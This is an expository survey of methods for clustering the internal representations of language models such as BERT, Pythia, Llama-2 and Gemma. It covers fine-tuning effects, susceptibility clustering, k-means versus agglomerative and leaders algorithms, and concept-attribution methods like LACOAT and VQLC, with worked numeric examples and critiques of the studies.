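In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared clusters before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT to judge whether a text was positive or negative, detect hate speech, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they ran the training text through the original and the fine-tuned model and made 600 clusters per layer.

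After training on sentiment, many of the original clusters remained in the lower layers, but the overlap shrank with depth and disappeared near the last layer. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers still overlapped with the original, perhaps because a model with shared weights cannot change its upper layers without changing the lower ones.

Even in the embedding layer, the overlap was 52% for BERT, 46% for XLM-RoBERTa and 38% for ALBERT. Durrani and colleagues take the incomplete overlap in lower layers as a sign that every layer changes substantially. Another explanation is that clusters are sensitive to small changes. Two clusters match only if at least 95% of the words in one are also in the other, so a few words moving to another cluster can prevent a match. Adding small random changes to the original vectors and clustering them again could help separate the two explanations.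 Without such a comparison, the decline from layer to layer is more informative than the overlap in any one layer.

The effect on grammatical clusters depended on the fine-tuning task. In the original BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part of speech. Training it to label parts of speech raised this to about 84%. Training it on sentiment reduced the share to less than 5% in the final layers, while the lower and middle layers kept many of their grammatical clusters. After fine-tuning, the final layers thus seem to organise words largely around what the output requires, so clusters from the last layer are a poor guide to what the original model had learned.

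The higher layers of the models trained on sentiment had what Durrani and colleagues call polarity clusters, which the original models lacked. A cluster counts as positive if at least 95% of its words come from texts labelled positive, and negative clusters are defined the same way. The models trained to detect hate speech had similar clusters, but those trained to compare sentences did not.

The words in a polarity cluster needn't be emotional. By the higher layers, a model may have added its prediction of the whole text's sentiment to every word's vector, so "film" in a favourable review could end up in a positive cluster. The models had also trained on these same texts and labels, which makes a clean separation easier.

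Durrani and colleagues tested whether the words affect predictions by adding words from a cluster, one at a time, to the start of other texts. They chose the five most effective clusters for each class on one set of texts and tested them on another. With BERT's sentiment model, negative words changed a positive prediction to a negative one in 41% to 44% of cases, depending on the layer the clusters came from. With ALBERT, the figure was 69% to 77%. The highest rate was 91.5%, for changing ALBERT's prediction from harmless to hateful. The reverse change worked in 0% of cases for ALBERT and at most 11.2% for BERT.

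They conclude that the models are fragile and rely heavily on individual words. This is reasonable for sentiment, although the study reports no comparison with randomly chosen words, some of which would also change predictions. The hate speech result is less clear because the clusters contain racial slurs. Putting a slur in front of a harmless sentence may make it hateful, so the new prediction could be correct. That would also explain why adding a polite word to a hateful sentence rarely changes the prediction, since the sentence is still hateful.

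### Clustering by how the model responds to changes

All the clusters so far group tokens with similar activations. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) instead groups tokens by how strongly each part of the model affects their prediction. It finds 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model that predicts the next token.

The measure, called susceptibility, starts from the trained model and makes many small changes to the weights of one component. A component might be an attention head, one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer. The changes come from a noisy form of training that stays close to the original weights. For each changed version, the researchers record the average loss on all tokens and the loss on each particular token. A token's loss is high when the model gives it a low probability. The susceptibility of component $C$ to token $y$ in context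 $x$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big]$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, $L$ is the average loss, and $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss caused by changing only component $C$. The covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together.

Suppose three changes to an attention head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the loss on a closing bracket is above average by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in the three cases, the covariance between the two sets of figures is 0.013 and the susceptibility is −0.013. This means that making the head worse harms predictions of the bracket more than predictions of most tokens. If the bracket's figures are instead 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, the susceptibility is +0.013, and its predictions are harmed less than most. Repeating the calculation for all 32 components gives each token a vector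 of 32 numbers. These numbers also estimate how the components would respond if the training data contained slightly more examples of that token in that context.

Two tokens should have similar vectors if they follow their contexts for similar reasons. The study supports this mathematically, by breaking the text's statistics into basic patterns and writing each token's vector as a weighted sum of the model's responses to those patterns. But computing the patterns would require the true probability of every token in every context, which nobody knows, so the link between a particular cluster and a particular pattern is a hypothesis.

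### Finding clusters with a graph

The researchers computed vectors for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 types of text, including web pages, program code, court opinions and mathematics exercises. They standardised each of the 32 columns and subtracted each row's mean. They then built a graph by linking every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving more weight to links between closer tokens.

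A good cluster in a graph has many links inside it and few to the outside. Conductance measures this for a set of tokens $S$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S)=\frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min(\mathrm{vol}(S),\mathrm{vol}(\bar S))}$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of all other tokens, $w(S,\bar S)$ is the total weight of the links between the two sets, and $\mathrm{vol}$ adds up the weights of the links at each token in a set, so a link inside the set counts twice. For example, if two triangles are joined by a single link and all links have weight 1, each triangle has one link to the outside and a volume of 7, so its conductance is 1/7, or about 0.14. The two corners of a triangle that don't connect to the other triangle have two links to the outside and a volume of 4, so their conductance is 0.5, which makes them a worse cluster than the whole triangle.

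To find sets with low conductance, the algorithm picks a random token and simulates a walk from it along the links, occasionally jumping back to the start. It ranks tokens by how often the walk visits them, then looks for the cut-off that gives the lowest conductance. If the best set includes more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the algorithm treats it as part of the large, dense main body and discards it. It also rejects sets of fewer than 20 tokens. It repeats this from new starting points until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

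Unlike k-means, this method doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave tokens unclustered. The 510 clusters contain 976 tokens on average, so about 64% of the tokens belong to a cluster. The result depends on choices such as the number of neighbours and the limits for rejecting sets, though the study reports that reasonable changes to these make little difference.

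### The 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

Many of the clusters separate different uses of the same symbol:

| Token | Uses in separate clusters |
|---|---|
| * | Multiplication; marking emphasis in formatted text |
| / | Division; dates; file paths and web addresses |
| ( | Function calls; lettered answer options |
| $ | Start of a formula; end of a formula |
| 00 | Minutes in a time; part of a hexadecimal number |

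Other clusters group different tokens with the same function. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains single letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. Program code and web pages have many clusters. HTML, for example, has separate clusters for the opening bracket of a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the start of the closing tag.

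Most of these examples concern punctuation, grammar and format, whereas the labels for BERT's clusters are mainly about topics. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this difference to the new measure. Pythia-14M is much smaller than BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters, and the BERT study removed very common words. Mathematics exercises also make up one-thirteenth of the Pythia sample, which helps explain the many clusters for variables and formulas.

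The clusters are also fairly narrow. Their average entropy, a measure of how varied the tokens are, is 1.23, about the same as for a cluster with two or three equally common tokens. So clusters like the modal verb one are not typical, and many contain mostly one token in one kind of context.

A control experiment replaced the noisy training with plain random changes to the weights. The same algorithm then found only 288 clusters, with 567 tokens each on average and less variety. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer had separate clusters. This is good evidence that the clusters depend on how the loss changes around the trained weights and would not appear with any disturbance of the model.

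The researchers then tested whether the clusters persist in five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they computed susceptibilities for the same tokens, built a new graph, and measured the conductance of the original 510 clusters in that graph. The clusters' conductance was well below 1 in every model, while random sets of tokens had a conductance of about 1.

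Random sets are a weak baseline. Many clusters consist mostly of one token, so they might stay together in the larger models only because occurrences of the same token have similar vectors. Comparing each cluster with random occurrences of the same tokens in other contexts would show whether the distinctions between uses also persist. All the models were trained on the same corpus, so the test cannot show whether models with different training would share the clusters.

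Clustering the larger models from scratch gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, and most of them resembled ones already found in the smallest model. A model with 100 times as many parameters probably doesn't make fewer distinctions. The study suggests that the measurements become noisier and that larger models respond to more patterns at once, which may blur the boundaries between clusters. The method also takes a lot of computing power, and the two largest models each required 40 high-end graphics processors for up to five days. It has therefore revealed the most detail in a very small model, and its usefulness for models of current size is untested.

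## Clustering larger datasets with k-means and the leaders algorithm

Many of the clusters described so far come from samples of about 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels. The sample size is limited because agglomerative clustering normally needs a table of the distances between all pairs of tokens.

### Why agglomerative clustering stops scaling

For 200,000 tokens, the full table has 40 billion entries and takes 320 GB at 8 bytes per number. It would take about 6.6 TB for the 906,000 tokens in the largest part-of-speech dataset that Hawasly and colleagues clustered. The BERT vectors for those tokens take only about 2.8 GB, at 768 numbers per vector and 4 bytes per number. Storing each pair only once would halve the table, but it would still grow with the square of the number of tokens.

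Ward's rule doesn't strictly need the table, because the score of a merge depends only on the sizes and means of the two clusters. A program could recompute distances whenever it needs them and store little more than the vectors. This would solve the memory problem, but the running time would still be quadratic.

Hawasly and colleagues compared agglomerative clustering with two alternatives and give these estimates of how the costs grow:

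| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | $N^2(D+\log N)$ | $N^2$ |
| Leaders, then agglomerative | up to $N^2$ for the first pass, then $M^2(D+\log M)$ | $M^2$ |
| K-means | $NKDI$ | $N(D+K)$ |

$N$ is the number of tokens, $D$ the length of each vector, $K$ the number of clusters, $I$ the number of rounds k-means runs, and $M$ the number of points that remain after the leaders algorithm merges nearby tokens. The time and memory k-means needs grow linearly with $N$ if the other quantities are fixed.

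### K-means step by step

K-means needs less computation because it compares each token only with the K cluster centres, not with other tokens. It then moves each centre to the mean of its tokens and repeats both steps until no token changes cluster.

The points 0, 10, 21, 33, 46 and 60 from the section on agglomerative clustering show how this works. With K = 2 and the first two points as starting centres, k-means proceeds as follows:

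| Round | Centres | Clusters | Sum of squares around new means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 10 | {0}, {10, 21, 33, 46, 60} | 1,566 |
| 2 | 0 and 34 | {0, 10}, {21, 33, 46, 60} | 896 |
| 3 | 5 and 40 | {0, 10, 21}, {33, 46, 60} | 585.3 |
| 4 | 10.3 and 46.3 | no change | 585.3 |

The sum of squares can never rise, because assigning a point to a nearer centre reduces its squared distance, and moving a centre to the mean of its points minimises the sum for those points. In this case k-means finds the best possible division, which Ward's method missed because it could not undo an early merge.

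But k-means can also get stuck. If it starts from 46 and 60, it arrives at {0, 10, 21, 33} and {46, 60}, with centres 16 and 53. The point 33 is 17 from its own centre and 20 from the other, so it stays. The sum is 704, the same as for Ward's method. Running k-means from several random starts reduces this risk.

K-means also favours compact, roughly round clusters. Suppose one row of points is at (0, 0), (2, 0), ..., (10, 0), and a second row is 3 units above it. Making each row a cluster gives a sum of squares of 140, while grouping the left halves together and the right halves together gives 59. K-means minimises this sum, so it favours the clusters that mix the rows. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* describes this as a limitation of k-means and says agglomerative clustering captures finer structure.

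But Ward's method has nearly the same bias. On these points it first joins neighbours within a row, then joins pairs across the rows. Single linkage would keep the rows separate, because neighbours within a row are only 2 units apart. Comparing k-means with Ward's method is therefore a poor test of whether either one misses long or irregular groups.

### The leaders algorithm

The leaders algorithm reduces the number of points before agglomerative clustering. It goes through the tokens once, in any order. If a token lies within a chosen distance τ of an existing leader, it becomes that leader's follower; otherwise, it becomes a new leader. The algorithm then replaces each leader and its followers with their mean, and agglomerative clustering groups the means.

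With τ = 12.5, the leaders algorithm processes the same six points in ascending order. The point 0 becomes a leader and 10 follows it. The point 21 is too far from 0, so it becomes a leader, and 33 follows it. The points 46 and 60 each become leaders. The four resulting clusters have means 5, 27, 46 and 60, and Ward's method merges them into two clusters, {0, 10, 21, 33} and {46, 60}.

If 10 comes first instead, 0 and 21 join its cluster, and 33, 46 and 60 become leaders. The means are then 10.3, 33, 46 and 60, and Ward's method produces {0, 10, 21} and {33, 46, 60}, so changing only the order of the data has changed the final clusters.

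Implementations can differ in other ways that matter. As Hawasly and colleagues describe the algorithm, a token can join any earlier point within τ, not just a leader. Read literally, this would allow chains, so points at 0, 10, 21 and 33, processed in that order, would all end up together. Hawasly and colleagues also don't say whether a mean of 500 tokens gets more weight than a single token. Without weights, the leaders pass reduces the influence of crowded regions, which probably contain many occurrences of common words.

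The pass can be slow because the algorithm may have to compare each new token with a very large number of leaders. Hawasly and colleagues used Annoy, a library that finds probable near neighbours without checking every point. Annoy can miss a leader that is close enough, and the token then starts an unnecessary group. They also had to search for a value of τ that left few enough points to fit in memory.

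### Comparing the three methods on BERT

Hawasly and colleagues clustered representations from BERT models fine-tuned on labels for parts of speech, categorial grammar and semantic tags. They used K = 600 throughout and limited memory to 500 GB. Within this limit, agglomerative clustering could handle only a sample of each dataset, while k-means and the leaders algorithm could use the full datasets.

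These are the results for the last layer in per cent, with alignment (the share of clusters that match a label) before the slash and coverage (the share of labels matched) after it:

| Labels | Agglomerative, sample | K-means, same sample | Leaders, full data | K-means, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8 / 60.0 | 60.2 / 60.0 | 62.0 / 71.1 | 68.3 / 75.5 |
| Categorial grammar | 67.2 / 22.6 | 70.5 / 23.6 | 73.5 / 25.5 | 76.8 / 25.9 |
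| Semantic tags | 46.8 / 50.7 | 58.8 / 59.7 | 58.2 / 61.2 | 68.0 / 67.2 |

For parts of speech, the sample has 245,000 tokens and the full dataset has 906,000. On this sample, 361 of the 600 k-means clusters matched a tag, compared with 287 of the agglomerative clusters, but both methods covered 27 tags. There appear to be 45 tags in total, since the coverage percentages are all multiples of 1/45.

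Some of this advantage may come from the scoring rule. A cluster needs at least six different words to count as a match, and agglomerative clustering produced more small clusters. Its median cluster had 275 words, versus 319 for k-means, and it had more very large clusters. We can't tell how much purer the k-means clusters were without knowing how many clusters failed only because they were too small.

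Using all the data raised k-means' part-of-speech alignment by another 8 points and its coverage by 15.5 points, or seven tags. Rare tags may need a larger sample to form clusters of their own. More text also makes it easier for a cluster to reach six different words, so the scoring rule may explain some of this gain.

The leaders method on the full data clearly beat agglomerative clustering on a sample, but for parts of speech it used almost four times as much text. K-means on the smaller sample achieved nearly the same alignment as leaders on the full data for parts of speech, and slightly higher alignment for semantic tags. Leaders covered more tags in both cases.

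Leaders did best on categorial grammar in layers 10 and 11, where its alignment was 79.0% and 78.3%, compared with 75.2% and 75.3% for k-means. But k-means had better coverage in layer 10, at 23.2% against 20.9%. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that a tree suits these labels because grammatical categories are built up hierarchically. This is possible, but k-means was ahead in layer 12 and also beat plain agglomerative clustering on the same grammar sample. The differences are small enough that a different order of tokens in the leaders pass might have changed which method did better.

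The results for two other models fine-tuned on parts of speech were similar. In RoBERTa's last layer, alignment was 56.8% for k-means on the full data, 51.7% for leaders, and 37.8% for agglomerative clustering on the sample. In XLM-RoBERTa, k-means and leaders were nearly equal, at 56.3% and 56.5%, with the same coverage.

All these comparisons use one family of scores, and Hawasly and colleagues acknowledge that these scores may miss other aspects of quality. K-means is clearly good at recovering linguistic labels from models trained on those labels, but part-of-speech scores can't show whether it would also have found BERT's separate groups of American and British rock bands.

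### Memory and time in practice

K-means has a much larger advantage in memory than in time. For parts of speech, it used 13.6 GB at its peak on 906,000 tokens, while agglomerative clustering used 450 GB on 245,000. The leaders method used 421 GB because the researchers chose τ to leave about as many points as the memory limit allowed.

K-means took 9.0 hours of processor time, compared with 13.8 for agglomerative clustering on the smaller sample and 14.2 for leaders, not counting the search for τ. These times are totals across all processor cores, so a program that uses several cores would finish sooner.

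The difference in time is modest because k-means ran from ten starts. Each round on the full data requires 906,000 × 600, or about 544 million, distances. The distance table for agglomerative clustering of the 245,000-token sample covers about 30 billion pairs, equivalent to 55 rounds of k-means, so ten starts of six rounds each require more distances than the table. On equal data the difference would be much larger, since agglomerative clustering of all 906,000 tokens would take almost 14 times as long as the sample did, or about eight days of processor time, even on a machine with enough memory.

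The figures for computing resources on the other two tasks are harder to use because the paper's tables give conflicting dataset sizes. The results table lists 923,000 tokens for categorial grammar and 797,000 for semantic tags, while the resource table swaps the two numbers. The results table is probably correct, because k-means used more memory for grammar (16.2 GB) than for semantic tags (13.0 GB), and its memory use should grow with the number of tokens.

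### More tokens with the same number of clusters

Hawasly and colleagues kept K at 600 for both the samples and the full datasets. For parts of speech, the average cluster therefore grew from 408 tokens in the sample to 1,510 in the full dataset. Dalvi and colleagues had taken a large number of clusters with more than 1,000 tokens as a sign that K was too low, so by their standard 600 clusters are too few for the full data. Keeping the average at 408 would take about 2,200 clusters, and each round of k-means would need almost four times as much computation as it does with 600.

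Fixing K makes alignment scores easier to compare, since alignment tends to rise with K. But it also means the larger dataset was not used to look for finer distinctions. With more text, a group such as ice hockey players might have enough members to form its own cluster, but only if K is large enough.

### Llama-2 and phrases

Because k-means takes less computation, Hawasly and colleagues could cluster representations from Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, and from its chat version. They did not fine-tune either model on the tags. The chat version's clusters matched parts of speech less well than the base model's in the early layers and slightly better in the later ones.

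They also tested filtering on layer 20 of the base model. Removing words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times cut the data in half. Alignment fell from 27.5% to 22.2%, and coverage fell from 55.6% (25 tags) to 28.9% (13 tags).

They conclude that the amount of data is essential for finding concepts in large language models. But the test is better evidence about which words to keep than about how much data is needed, because the upper limit of 1,000 removes the most common closed-class words, which some tags depend on. Removing a random half of the tokens would show the effect of size alone, and might reduce coverage much less.

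Keeping very common words also has a drawback. K-means adds up squared distances over all tokens, so a word with 15,000 occurrences has 15,000 times the influence of a word that occurs once. K-means may then assign several centres to slightly different uses of one common word. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* dropped tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times because tokens such as "int" and ";" tended to produce large, uninformative clusters. The study used k-means to group about 310,000 tokens into 350 clusters, so using a less demanding algorithm did not remove the need to choose which tokens to include.

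In another preliminary experiment, Hawasly and colleagues looked for phrases of two to five words in the clusters of a BERT model fine-tuned on sentiment. Phrases matter for this task because a phrase like "run-of-the-mill" expresses a judgement that its separate words do not. They found more phrases with k-means than with agglomerative clustering, and show examples of clusters with positive and negative phrases. The higher count is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the phrases in a cluster belong together or that the model treats each phrase as a unit.

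### From one million tokens to ten million

Llama-2-7B's vectors have 4,096 numbers each, although Hawasly and colleagues give the figure as 10,000, apparently by mistake. Ten million such vectors from one layer take about 164 GB at 4 bytes per number, or 82 GB at 2 bytes. All 32 layers would take about 5.2 TB at 4 bytes. A full distance table for ten million tokens would take 800 TB, but the distances to 600 centres take only 24 GB, and a program can compute them in smaller batches. At this scale, the main storage problem for k-means is the vectors.

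*Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) describes mini-batch k-means, which updates the centres using small random samples instead of the full dataset. Each centre is a running average of the tokens assigned to it. If a centre at 10 has already received four tokens and a new one arrives at 20, the centre moves to (4 × 10 + 20)/5 = 12. Only the current batch and the centres need to be in memory, and 600 centres of width 4,096 take about 10 MB.

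The method loses some accuracy because early tokens continue to affect a centre's average even if they would now belong to another cluster. That paper describes its convergence as comparable to that of standard k-means, but the paper is about clustering documents. *CSAttention* (2026) applies mini-batch k-means to the vectors that a language model's attention uses to determine which earlier tokens are relevant. The clustering is meant to make the model run faster, so the paper doesn't test whether people could interpret the clusters.

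A GPU (graphics processor) can also run ordinary k-means much faster. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) clustered vectors of 2,048 numbers from a Qwen model. K-means on a GPU took about 7 minutes and 17.5 GB of memory for 500,000 tokens. Agglomerative clustering on an ordinary processor took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, reached 229 GB at 200,000, and failed on larger sets. The difference in time is due to both the hardware and the algorithms, but the memory problem would be worse on a GPU, which usually has less memory than a large server.

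The number of clusters can affect running time as much as the number of tokens does. *FlashHead* (2026) reports that dividing the 128,256 vocabulary vectors of Llama-3.2 into 8,016 clusters took 4 hours on one GPU. These are static vectors without context, and the method does extra work to make all clusters the same size. Even so, a run with thousands of clusters may take hours rather than minutes.

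*GEM-KMeans* (2026) lists FAISS, cuML and Flash-KMeans as existing GPU options. In the newest of these, *Flash-KMeans*, Yang, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that standard GPU programs spend most of the assignment step moving data. In one test with 1,024 clusters, computing the distances took 2.6 milliseconds, while writing them to memory and reading them back took about 23. Their program goes through the centres in blocks and keeps only the nearest one found so far for each point, which still gives exact k-means. They report that it runs up to 33 times as fast as cuML and over 200 times as fast as FAISS, and they ran it on up to one billion points by loading the data in pieces.

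Those gains may be smaller for language-model activations. The test with 1,024 clusters used vectors of only 128 numbers. For each point, a standard program reads those 128 numbers, then writes and rereads 1,024 distances, moving 2,176 numbers in total. Avoiding the table of distances reduces that total by a factor of 17. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the reduction is only a factor of 1.3 with 600 clusters, where the standard program moves 5,296 numbers, and would be about 11 with 20,000 clusters. The new method should therefore help most in studies that use many clusters to look for very fine distinctions.

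### Leaders on a stream of activations

The leaders algorithm can also produce the final clusters, without agglomerative clustering afterwards. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses it this way on activations from models such as Google's Gemma-2-2B. The program processes activations as the model produces them and stores only the leaders and a few statistics about their followers. Its largest run grouped 15.1 million activations into 20,295 clusters. At 4 bytes per number, the leaders take about 0.2 GB, whereas all the activations would have taken 139 GB.

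The method first subtracts a common centre from every activation and scales the result to length 1, so that only direction matters. It then measures the distances between pairs of activations in a sample and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of those distances. At the 1st percentile, an activation can join a cluster only if it is closer to the leader than about 99% of the sampled pairs are to each other. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the 1st percentile gave the 20,295 clusters, while the 10th gave 203.

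The leaders stay fixed because clusters with moving averages tended to absorb most of the data. For example, with a threshold of 12.5 and a fixed leader at 0, a point at 10 joins the cluster but points at 15 and 20 do not. If the cluster's position is instead its running mean, it moves to 5 after 10 joins and to 8.3 after 15 joins, which brings 20 within range too.

The number of clusters now depends on both the data and when the program stops. It stops once a batch of 16,384 activations produces no new cluster. If new clusters still appear at an average of one per batch, a given batch has about a 37% chance of producing none. The program can therefore stop before it has found every cluster, and Rumbelow did not test how a stricter stopping rule would change the number of clusters.

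More clusters preserve more information. Rumbelow trained simple classifiers to predict properties of texts, such as their topic or sentiment, using only the share of tokens in each cluster. With 203 clusters, they reached 82% of the accuracy of classifiers that used the activations directly, and with 20,295 clusters, 90.5%. Using a hundred times as many clusters thus improved accuracy moderately on these broad properties, though it could help more with narrow distinctions.

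The order of the data still matters, as it did with the six points. Rumbelow ran the algorithm with five different orders, paired up the most similar clusters between runs, and measured the cosine similarity of their means. A score calculated from a single run helped predict which clusters would reappear:

$$D_i=\log_{10}(n_i c_i^2)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in cluster $i$, and $c_i$ is the length of the average of their unit vectors, which is 1 if they all point in the same direction. A cluster of 100 tokens with $c_i=0.9$ scores 1.9, while one of 1,000 tokens with $c_i=0.2$ scores 1.6, because its vectors are less aligned.

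The highest-scoring 20% of clusters had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 between runs, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest-scoring 20%. Researchers can use the score to set aside the least reliable clusters without repeating the run. But the score only ranks clusters, so a high score does not guarantee that a particular cluster will appear again. Checking a claim about one cluster still requires a second run with the data in a different order.

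## Explaining predictions with clusters and learned codebooks

A cluster can be pure and reappear in every run without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers link the cluster to a particular prediction, remove it from the activations and check whether the output changes.

### How LACOAT explains a prediction

In 2024, Yu and colleagues introduced LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), which explains individual predictions using clusters in the training data. It first clusters the training data's token representations in each layer with Ward's rule. For tasks that classify whole texts, it also includes the markers at the start of each text, so a cluster may consist of words, markers or both.

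The second step finds the tokens in a new text that contributed most to the prediction. LACOAT uses integrated gradients, which moves from a vector of zeros to the actual vector $x$ in 500 small steps and adds up how sensitive the score of the predicted class, $F$, is to each coordinate along the way:

$$a_i=x_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(tx)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

A token's attribution is the sum of the values $a_i$ for its coordinates. LACOAT selects tokens from the highest attribution down until they account for at least half of the total. If the top two tokens are "dull" with 35% and "plot" with 20%, it selects these two.

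In the third step, a logistic regression classifier assigns each selected token to a cluster. It is trained on the clustered tokens, with their cluster numbers as labels. The classifier is almost always right in the lower layers but less reliable in the last one. For BERT, it chose the correct cluster for 84% of held-out tokens in part-of-speech tagging but only 68% in judging film reviews, so nearly a third of the explanations for reviews could show the wrong cluster. Many of these errors may still lead to a similar cluster, since the correct one was among the classifier's top five choices 94% of the time.

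In the last step, ChatGPT describes what the text and the cluster have in common. Yu and colleagues don't tell it the model's prediction. When they did, it explained how the text, the cluster and the predicted label fitted together even if the label was wrong.

The explanations differ by layer. In one example from RoBERTa, the most important word in a negative review belonged to an embedding-layer cluster of comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative. In layer 6, the cluster contained mostly negative adjectives and adverbs. In the last layer, the most important token was the opening marker, so the explanation consisted of similar reviews from the training data.

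Four annotators judged explanations for 50 predictions. The clusters helped them understand 44, but ChatGPT's descriptions helped with only 17. Of the 22 wrong predictions, the clusters helped with 17 and the descriptions with one. In these cases, the descriptions often reported no relationship, which could be a useful warning, but most annotators found it unhelpful.

In a second test, annotators rated LACOAT at least as useful as two other explanation methods for 89% of the examples. But they saw LACOAT's clusters from three layers and only one layer for each of the other methods. More importantly, both tests measure whether an explanation seems plausible to people, who can't see whether the model used the cluster.

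### Removing a concept direction

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the model uses to make a prediction. To test it, Yu and colleagues averaged the members of each concept's cluster to get a concept vector. They then subtracted this vector from the opening marker's last-layer vector, which the classifier takes as input. For RoBERTa, this changed 44% of predictions about film reviews, while subtracting random vectors of the same length changed only 0.14%.

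The effect of subtraction depends on how long the concept vector is. Later studies instead use orthogonal projection, which removes everything that lies along the concept's direction, regardless of the concept vector's length. For a representation $h$ and a concept vector $v$, the result is

$$h_\perp=h-\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

Suppose $h=(5,5)$ and $v=(3,1)$. Then $h\cdot v=20$ and $\lVert v\rVert^2=10$, so the part to remove is $2v=(6,2)$. This leaves $(-1,3)$, which is at right angles to $v$.

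Suppose a classifier computes the score $s=0.5h_1-0.1h_2$ and converts it to the probability of "positive" with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score for $(5,5)$ is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The score for $(-1,3)$ is −0.8, which gives 0.31. Confidence in the original prediction falls by 0.57, and the predicted label changes. Subtracting $v$ only once would have given $(2,4)$ and a probability of 0.65.

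Removing the direction $(1,5)$ does not change the prediction, since $0.5\times1-0.1\times5=0$, even though this direction accounts for 69% of the squared length of $h$. The test can thus distinguish a direction the classifier uses from one that is merely prominent in the representation.

### What a change in confidence proves

If removing the part of the representation along $v$ changes the model's confidence, the output depends on that part. This is causal evidence, which neither clustering nor an ordinary probe provides. Removing it in the last layer, however, shows only what the final classifier uses, not how earlier layers produced the representation.

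A change in the prediction also doesn't show that the model uses what the cluster's name describes. Suppose one cluster contains positive reviews of comedies and another contains positive reviews of thrillers. Both concept vectors probably point towards "positive", so removing either could change the prediction even if the model ignores genre. A good control is to remove the vector of another cluster with the same label. If this changes the prediction equally, the test gives no evidence that genre matters.

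The size of the change is hard to interpret because $v$ is an average of vectors similar to $h$. The fraction of $h$'s squared length that projection removes is the squared cosine between $h$ and $v$. If the cosine is 0.95, this is 90%, and if $h$ is exactly its cluster's average, nothing remains. A random direction in 768 dimensions accounts for 1/768 of the squared length on average, or 0.13%. A comparison with random directions therefore mostly shows that removing much more of $h$ has a larger effect.

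A small change doesn't prove that the model ignores a concept either. The same information may lie along other directions, or the classifier may be so certain that losing some evidence barely changes the probability. If its score falls from 20 to 10, for example, the probability stays above 0.9999.

### Learning a codebook with VQLC

LACOAT's clustering step needs too much memory for large datasets. Yu and colleagues (2026) propose replacing it with VQLC (Vector Quantized Latent Concepts), which learns a codebook, a fixed-size set of vectors called codes. VQLC assigns each token representation to the nearest code. It trains a small network on the language model's activations and leaves the language model unchanged.

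An encoder transforms the token representation $h$ into a vector $z$ of the same length. It adds the output of a small non-linear network to a linear transformation of $h$ and normalises the result. VQLC then finds the code $e_j$ with the smallest squared Euclidean distance to $z$. A decoder tries to reconstruct $h$ from this code alone, using a linear transformation and another small network.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

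$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+0.25\,\lVert z-\mathrm{sg}[e_j]\rVert^2$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is small when the decoder's output $\hat h$ is close to $h$. The second, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's outputs close to their codes. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that this term changes only the encoder, not the code. Both terms are necessary. With only the commitment loss, the encoder could make the loss zero by giving every token the same vector, and the tokens would then be indistinguishable.

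Choosing the nearest code makes the encoder hard to train. A tiny change in $z$ usually doesn't change which code is nearest, so the reconstruction loss stays the same and can't guide updates to the encoder. VQLC uses a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which computes how the loss would change if the chosen code moved slightly, then updates the encoder as if moving $z$ would have the same effect.

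The codes themselves follow moving averages. For each code, VQLC keeps a weighted count $n_j$ of its tokens and a weighted sum $m_j$ of their encoder outputs. After each batch, it updates them:

$$n_j\leftarrow0.99\,n_j+0.01\,c_j,\qquad m_j\leftarrow0.99\,m_j+0.01\,s_j,\qquad e_j\leftarrow\frac{m_j}{n_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of tokens in the batch that belong to the code and $s_j$ is the sum of their encoder outputs. Suppose a one-dimensional code at 10 has $n_j=10$ and $m_j=100$, and a batch adds 20 tokens whose encoder outputs average 16. The new count is 10.1 and the new sum is 102.2, so the code moves to 10.12. After 100 more batches, this batch will have 37% of its original weight. Reducing the weight of old batches is necessary because their encoder outputs become outdated as the encoder changes.

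If a code receives no tokens for 100 training steps, VQLC moves it to the encoder output of a token that is far from the code that token is assigned to. VQLC also tries to avoid unused codes by starting with a spread-out set. The first code is the point farthest from the overall average, and each new one is the point farthest from all the codes chosen so far. For the six points 0, 10, 21, 33, 46 and 60, this gives 60, then 0, then 33. A drawback of this rule is that it favours outliers. On news articles with a Qwen model, random starting positions produced a larger confidence change (0.226) than positions chosen by this rule (0.195).

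After training, VQLC assigns all the training tokens once more and averages the encoder outputs for each code. These averages are its concept vectors.

### How VQLC differs from k-means

VQLC and k-means both assign each token to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and use averages as those centres. Without the encoder and decoder, VQLC would be close to mini-batch k-means, except that its averages gradually give less weight to older data. VQLC's main addition is learning a new space in which to measure the distances.

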